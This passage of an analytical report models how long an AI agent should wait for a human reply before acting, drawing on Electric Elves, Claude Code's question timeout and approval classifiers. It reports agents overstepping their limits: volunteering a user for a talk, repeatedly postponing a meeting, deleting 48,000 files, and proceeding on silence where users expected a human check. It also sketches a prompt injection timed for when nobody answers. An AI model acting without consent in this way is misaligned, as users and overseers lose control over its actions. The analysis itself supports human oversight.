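Unlike a server, an engineer who learns that the agent acts after ten minutes may hurry to answer, or may stop answering because the agent will go ahead anyway. Changing the timeout can therefore change the hazard it was based on, making old records a worse guide. The critical rate, the censored likelihood and the random comparison don't depend on what the agent is waiting for, so it can still use them if it keeps measuring after each change.

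Agents also have an advantage over the server controller, because they can leave a request open after turning to a fallback and record a late reply. Once the controller has rebooted a server, nobody can know when it would have recovered. Late replies show at least part of the tail, though they will understate the true hazard after the timeout because some people won't bother to answer a question that no longer matters.

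An agent can see the rest by waiting longer on a few requests chosen at random. Extending the limit for the database change from 30 minutes to 40 lowers the average value by about 1 per request, so doing this for one request in ten lowers it by only 0.1. But the agent learns slowly this way. Out of 1,000 requests, 100 would get the longer limit, about 27 of those would still be open at minute 30, and about three of those 27 would get a reply in the extra ten minutes.

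## What should an agent do when the timeout arrives?

The meeting assistants in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* were part of Electric Elves, a system that ten members of a University of Southern California research group used every day in the second half of 2000. Each user had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and offered its user as a speaker. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings in seven months, so they often had to deal with a person who didn't answer.

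The first Fridays learned from examples which decisions to leave to their users, then waited indefinitely for a reply. A five-minute limit worked better, but Fridays using it still made mistakes. Besides the wrongly cancelled research meeting, one Friday volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give, and another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it was following a rule it had learned.

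Five minutes was a poor limit for most of the questions the Fridays asked. Scerri and colleagues estimated average reply times and assumed a constant reply rate in each situation. The last column here is based on those estimates and that assumption.

| Request | Average reply time | Replies within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Dialog box on a workstation | 5 minutes | 63% |
| Message to a handheld device | 1 hour | 8% |
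| Whether to give a presentation | about 2 days | 0.2% |

For the presentation, a five-minute limit was almost the same as not asking. According to the model, such a limit works well if the agent decides about as well as its user, but very badly if the user's decision is worth ten times as much as the agent's.

The group replaced the fixed limit with a plan for each decision. Friday weighed where its user was, how soon the meeting would start and how much a mistake would matter, and worked out in advance what to do in each of 2,800 situations. One resulting plan was to ask the user, wait, and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user still hadn't answered. Postponing gives the user longer to answer before anyone is left waiting in the room, though it doesn't settle whether the user will come.

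In the model, a postponement is most valuable when replies are neither very quick nor very slow. A user who averages two days to reply has a 0.5% chance of replying in an extra 15 minutes, so the postponement achieves almost nothing. A user who averages five minutes will probably reply soon anyway. Each postponement also annoys the other people at the meeting more than the last, so the group ruled out a fourth.

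Users could also forbid actions. Some banned moving meetings to lunchtime, and some banned any decision made without them in certain situations. A user might do this for meetings that start while they are in their office, because they always answer there. If a user had forbidden every action in some situation, the planner also avoided any earlier step that might lead to it, so a Friday couldn't wait until it had no permitted action left.

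### Sixty seconds in Claude Code

A fixed limit returned on 1 July 2026, when Anthropic released version 2.1.198 of its coding agent. Alders's *Claude Code* (2026) describes a 60-second timer on AskUserQuestion, a tool the model uses to stop mid-task and offer the user a choice of answers. When the timer ran out, the agent could carry on without human direction. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), which compares the released files with the previous version, independently lists new variables for "AFK" (away from keyboard) timeouts and countdowns.

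nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, which retells Alders's analysis, gives the details. After a minute without a response, the software told the model that the user might be away and to "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." The countdown appeared on screen only for the last 20 seconds. Requests for permission to use a tool and requests to approve a plan were exempt and went on waiting. But some users had switched permission requests off or approved deployment commands in advance, and for them a question might be the only point at which the agent stopped.

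Anthropic reversed the default within days. According to the release notes for version 2.1.200, Claude Code no longer continues without an answer by default, but users can opt in to a timeout. The setting accepts 60 seconds, 5 minutes, 10 minutes or "never", the default, according to the documentation. Claude Code reads it only from a user's own settings, so a downloaded project can't switch the timer on.

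Thariq, the developer responsible, explained the change on Hacker News. Users had told him that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and feedback on the change inside the company had been good. He apologised for not having made the timer optional and listed it in the release notes from the start. He said he hadn't meant the tool as a safety gate, but accepted that some people used it as one. One sympathetic commenter had left a project running for hours and returned to find that Claude had stopped early on to ask a question.

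That commenter was away, but an idle timer can't distinguish an absent user from one who is reading the question. *make claude code wait for your answer again* objects that a minute is too little time to think before the agent decides. When someone is at the screen thinking, the reply rate starts low and then rises, so a one-minute limit can expire just as a reply becomes more likely.

A half-finished answer is good evidence that someone is there, so it should extend the wait. The timer instead submitted whatever the user had selected so far. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) adds that the opt-in version sends the currently selected option, or no option if none is selected, rather than the one marked "Recommended". A user who has highlighted an option without confirming it may only have been reading it.

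Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported a related fault in which the model received an expired question as one the user had deliberately skipped. Someone who skips a question has seen it and left the choice to the agent, so an agent that mistakes an absent user for one who skipped will be too confident that the user doesn't mind. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user found that a later fix for the timeout helped but didn't fully solve the problem.

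Software may not follow its timeout setting. *askUserQuestionTimeout が効かない／効きすぎるときの見分け方* (claudehowto, 2026) describes one report of Claude Code continuing after 200 seconds with the timeout set to "never", and another of it waiting indefinitely with the timeout set to 60 seconds. In the first case, the user suspected a leftover variable that set the timer separately. A developer who relies on a timeout should test it by leaving a question unanswered.

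### Timers that approve and timers that cancel

A timeout needs a default as well as a length, and developers have chosen both blocking the action and letting it run. Anthropic (2026) added a setting in November under which Claude Code refuses any action that would otherwise wait for permission, then continues the task. In this report's terms, the timeout is zero and the default is to drop the action. The same month, Anthropic gave developers who build their own approval checks an option to block an action when the check fails. Without that option, the action runs.

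When an outside service asked the user to fill in a form, Claude Code's cloud sessions used to cancel the request without showing it to the user. Since 31 October, the form has appeared on screen. The old behaviour was safe in the sense that nothing happened, but it gave the user no chance to say yes.

With the usual 30-minute timeout, 27% of requests to make the database change expire. The plan is worth 65.55 if the agent then runs the change and 53.4 if it cancels. If the loss from a harmful change is 5,000 instead of 1,000, the plan is worth 11.55 if the agent runs the change and still 53.4 if it cancels. A system that always approves on expiry, or always cancels, will therefore be wrong for some requests even if its timeout is the right length.

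*Proceed Without Asking*, by the Claude user elliotmilco, quotes a prompt telling the model that nobody is watching, that it should take reversible steps without asking, and that it should stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. This sets a timeout of zero for reversible steps and an unlimited one for the actions that require stopping. elliotmilco objected that somebody was watching and could have answered in seconds. If the reply rate is that high, even a small gain from a reply justifies a short wait.

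### What a sixty-second limit assumes

Nobody has published the reply times of Claude Code users, but the Lomax example gives a sense of what a one-minute limit implies. With α = 1.5 and β = 10, the best timeout is 1.5·G/c − 10 minutes. Setting this to 1 gives

G/c = 11/1.5 ≈ 7.3 minutes.

A 60-second timeout is therefore best only if an answer is worth about 7 minutes of delay. A 5-minute timeout is best if the answer is worth 10 minutes, and a 10-minute timeout if it is worth about 13. All three suit questions of nearly the same importance, and the only other option is to wait forever.

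The next table shows how much each setting gains over acting at once, measured in minutes of delay.

| Value of a reply, G/c (minutes) | 60 seconds | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | Never | Best timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −2.6 | −15 | 0 (don't wait) |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −10 | 0.9 (5 minutes) |
| 50 | 5.7 | 19.1 | 26.5 | 30 | 34.9 (65 minutes) |
| 500 | 66 | 224 | 317 | 480 | 482 (12 hours) |

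A question about a variable name might belong in the first row and one about deleting data in the last. "Never" is close to the best choice for important questions and the worst for trivial ones. With a 60-second limit, the user can't lose much on a trivial question but loses most of the benefit of being asked an important one. If a product must use one setting for everything, the choice should depend on the share of questions in each row. Anthropic's eventual default suits users who are mostly asked important questions.

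In a better design, the model would roughly estimate the value of each question, and the software would set the timeout from that estimate and the user's past reply times. The model may misjudge the value, as the evidence on overconfidence suggests, so the software should also set a minimum wait for certain kinds of action.

### Doing something in between

When the timeout arrives, an agent may have a better option than running the change or dropping it. For example, it could rename the database column instead of deleting it. Programs that still need the column would fail, but an engineer could restore the old name in seconds. Suppose renaming gains 80 of the 100 if the change is sound and loses 50 if it is harmful. Its expected value is 0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 50 = 73.5, compared with 45 for deleting.

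With such a good fallback, the gain from a reply shrinks to 95 − 73.5 = 21.5, and the critical rate rises to 0.047 per minute. The best timeout falls from 30 minutes to 20. With that timeout, the plan is worth only about 1 more than renaming the column immediately.

If renaming the column lets everyone get back to work, the agent can also rename it at once, leave the request open, and delete the column when the engineer agrees. Deleting it adds another 20 if the change is sound. If 76% of requests get an answer, as in the first 40 minutes of the engineer's records, this plan is worth 73.5 + 0.76 × 0.95 × 20 ≈ 88, compared with 65.55 for the best plan without the reversible step.

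This reasoning depends on the step being as reversible as the agent believes. If the only program that reads the column produces a monthly report, nobody may notice the failure for weeks. If the loss is then 1,000 again, renaming the column is worth 26, which is less than deleting it is worth. The agent that deleted 48,000 files through a misunderstood folder link would presumably have called its command safe too. Small steps also add up, as they did when the Friday agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, so an agent should consider the total loss from the whole series before taking the next step.

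Doing other work while waiting reduces the delay cost instead. If three quarters of the loss from waiting comes from sitting idle, and the agent has other useful work, c falls from 1 to 0.25 and the critical rate falls from 0.02 to 0.005. The engineer's reply hazard is still 0.012 after half an hour, so the agent should keep the request open longer than 40 minutes. This would also have helped the commenter whose project stopped early on, if much of the project didn't depend on the answer.

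The agent can even work on parts of the task that depend on the human's answer, at the risk of having to redo them. For the database change, a no is unlikely, so if its chance is 5%, an agent that works for an hour assuming a yes wastes three minutes on average. For the checkout in the opening example, both answers about the coupon may be equally likely, and an agent that assumed one of them for an hour would waste thirty minutes on average.

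The agent can also ask a classifier, a program that judges actions automatically, instead of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes using one as a substitute for human approval, and observes that people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. According to Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026. A classifier answers almost at once, so the agent barely has to wait.

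Whether to wait for the engineer as well depends on what the classifier misses. Suppose it catches 80% of harmful database changes and never flags a sound one. The changes it passes have about a 1% risk of harm, so a human reply adds only about 10 and the critical rate rises to 0.096 per minute. The engineer never replies that fast, so the agent should run the change. Acting on the classifier's output is worth 85 overall. A classifier that missed the same rare, enormous losses as the agent would give a false sense of safety, because a human is most useful in those cases.

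### When a reminder helps

An agent can also ask again. The mathematics comes from the study of processes that someone stops and starts afresh whenever they take too long. The physicists Eliazar and Reuveni call it sharp restart when this happens after a fixed time τ. If each new request draws a fresh reply time from the same distribution, the average total wait is

M(τ) = ∫₀^τ S(t) dt / (1 − S(τ)).

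The numerator is the average length of one round, which ends when the agent gets a reply or sends a reminder. A round ends in a reply with probability 1 − S(τ), so the agent needs 1/(1 − S(τ)) rounds on average.

A reminder at time τ helps if the expected further wait is then longer than the average wait for a new request. This is always true for the Lomax engineer, whose replies take 20 minutes on average, because the expected further wait starts at 20 minutes and grows with every minute of silence. A reminder every 30 minutes cuts the average wait to 11.4 minutes, and one every 10 minutes cuts it to 9.1.

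Reminders make no difference if the reply rate is constant, and they lengthen the wait if it rises. For example, the average wait for the engineer who will look through all requests at some point in the next hour is 30 minutes, but a reminder every half hour that really restarted the process would raise it to 45. A ticket system has this effect if it moves a request to the back of the queue whenever someone edits it.

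Taken literally, the formula implies that an agent should send reminders as often as possible whenever the hazard only falls. A one-minute interval reduces the Lomax wait to 7 minutes, and shorter intervals bring it close to 6.7. But the formula leaves out the attention that each reminder takes. If each reminder lowers the plan's value by 5, as reading a request did earlier, the best interval is about 15 minutes. The wait and the reminders together then subtract 11.5 on average, so the plan is worth 83.5, compared with 79.9 for giving up after 65 minutes.

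The assumption of a fresh reply time is harder to defend. It's reasonable if the engineer missed the first message or lost it in a long inbox, but not if the engineer is out of the building. In the earlier example, the engineer is at the desk with a probability of 80% and otherwise takes 100 minutes to reply. An agent that assumed a fresh reply time would expect ten-minute reminders to cut the average wait from 24 minutes to 7.5. But an engineer who was away for the first message is still away when the reminder arrives, so the average wait stays at 24 minutes.

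The reason for a falling hazard matters once the agent can send reminders as well as wait or stop, because it determines whether reminders help. The agent can test this by sending reminders for a random half of its overdue requests and comparing how soon replies arrive in each half. A reminder through another channel or to another person is more likely to give a fresh chance of a reply. The Fridays could reach their users by phone as well as on screen, and their planner applied a larger penalty to a phone message than to a dialog box.

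### Telling people about the limit

An agent can also announce its limit with the request, which may change when people reply. Some people will hurry to answer before the deadline, and others will put the question off until just before it. Both responses make the hazard rise towards the limit, so an agent that shortened its timeout based on old records would give up just as a reply was becoming more likely. Who stays silent depends on what the agent says it will do at the deadline. If it says it will run the change, people who agree can keep quiet, and those who object have to speak up. If it says it will drop the change, those who agree have to speak up instead.

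Which announcement is better depends on the loss from a harmful change. Suppose the engineer has an 80% chance of reading the notice, and those who need to respond take 5 minutes on average to do so. The table gives the value of each plan at its best deadline.

| Loss from a harmful change | "I will run this unless you object" | "I will drop this unless you approve" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69.8 | 66.1 |
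| 5,000 | 22.1 | 66.1 |

Announcing that silence means yes works slightly better than requiring explicit approval when a bad change would do little harm, but much worse when it would do a lot. The difference comes from notices that nobody reads. If silence means yes, an unread notice may let a bad change through, whereas if approval is required, the only harm is losing a good change.

Announcing a limit also makes it harder to change. If an agent says it will act at 15:00 and then waits longer, perhaps because it has seen the engineer come online, people learn that its deadlines don't matter. If it acts at 14:50, it breaks its word to anyone who planned to object at 14:55. A sensible compromise is for the agent to act no earlier than the announced time, and to wait longer only if it gives a reason.

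### Should some actions never follow from silence?

The formula gives an answer for every action, even deleting a company's only backup. Many people would prefer a rule that no length of silence permits such an action. Under that rule, the agent's fallback for such actions is "drop", whatever its own estimate of V_0.

For the database change, such a rule lowers the value of the plan by about 12 per request, from 65.55 to about 54. Running the change without an answer seems to be worth 45, so the rule is worth having if the harm the agent overlooks averages more than 45. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing 450,000 would reach that average, and an agent could make thousands of changes without learning of a risk that small.

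Security is another reason not to treat silence as permission. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file that it will read. A commenter replying to Thariq pointed out that a question to the user can serve as the last defence against this, because the user has the final say. If silence counts as permission, an attacker only needs to get the request sent at three in the morning. Records of past replies would then misrepresent the risk, because the attacker chooses times when nobody is likely to answer.

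A rule is also easier to understand than a calculation. A user who knows that the agent never deletes data without a yes can go to lunch without working out its timeout. The Electric Elves group allowed bans for a similar reason. Users often knew more about their own habits than the designers did, but couldn't have expressed this as probabilities.

Doing nothing can also cause harm. If a server is about to run out of memory and restarting it needs approval, an agent that can't act without a reply will let the server fail whenever nobody is available. The agent needs permission in advance for such precautions, with conditions that the engineer has had time to think about.

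Rules also produce approval requests, and people who get too many start to approve them without reading. This makes every reply less valuable. Some people will turn the requests off, as some Claude Code users did. A short list of forbidden actions is therefore likely to prevent more harm than a long one.

The companies' guidance mostly tells their models to weigh the drawbacks of waiting against those of acting. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, acknowledges that stopping for human input on a long task can waste a lot of time. It suggests finding a way to ask someone while continuing to work, or making clear, reversible choices. It also asks for special caution before potentially destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. Its absolute prohibitions cover a few catastrophic actions, such as helping with weapons of mass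 destruction, but not ordinary destructive commands.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec likewise says the model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. For autonomous work, it calls for an agreed scope that includes a shutdown timer, after which the model must stop unless someone extends its permission. This timer works the opposite way from Claude Code's, because the agent loses authority when no one replies instead of gaining it.

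Neither document specifies how long a model should wait for a reply, so whoever builds the software around it has to decide. Any absolute rule is also better enforced in that software, because a model that has misjudged an action may also misjudge whether the rule covers it. For example, a program that blocks deletion until it receives an explicit yes will keep blocking it for as long as no one replies.
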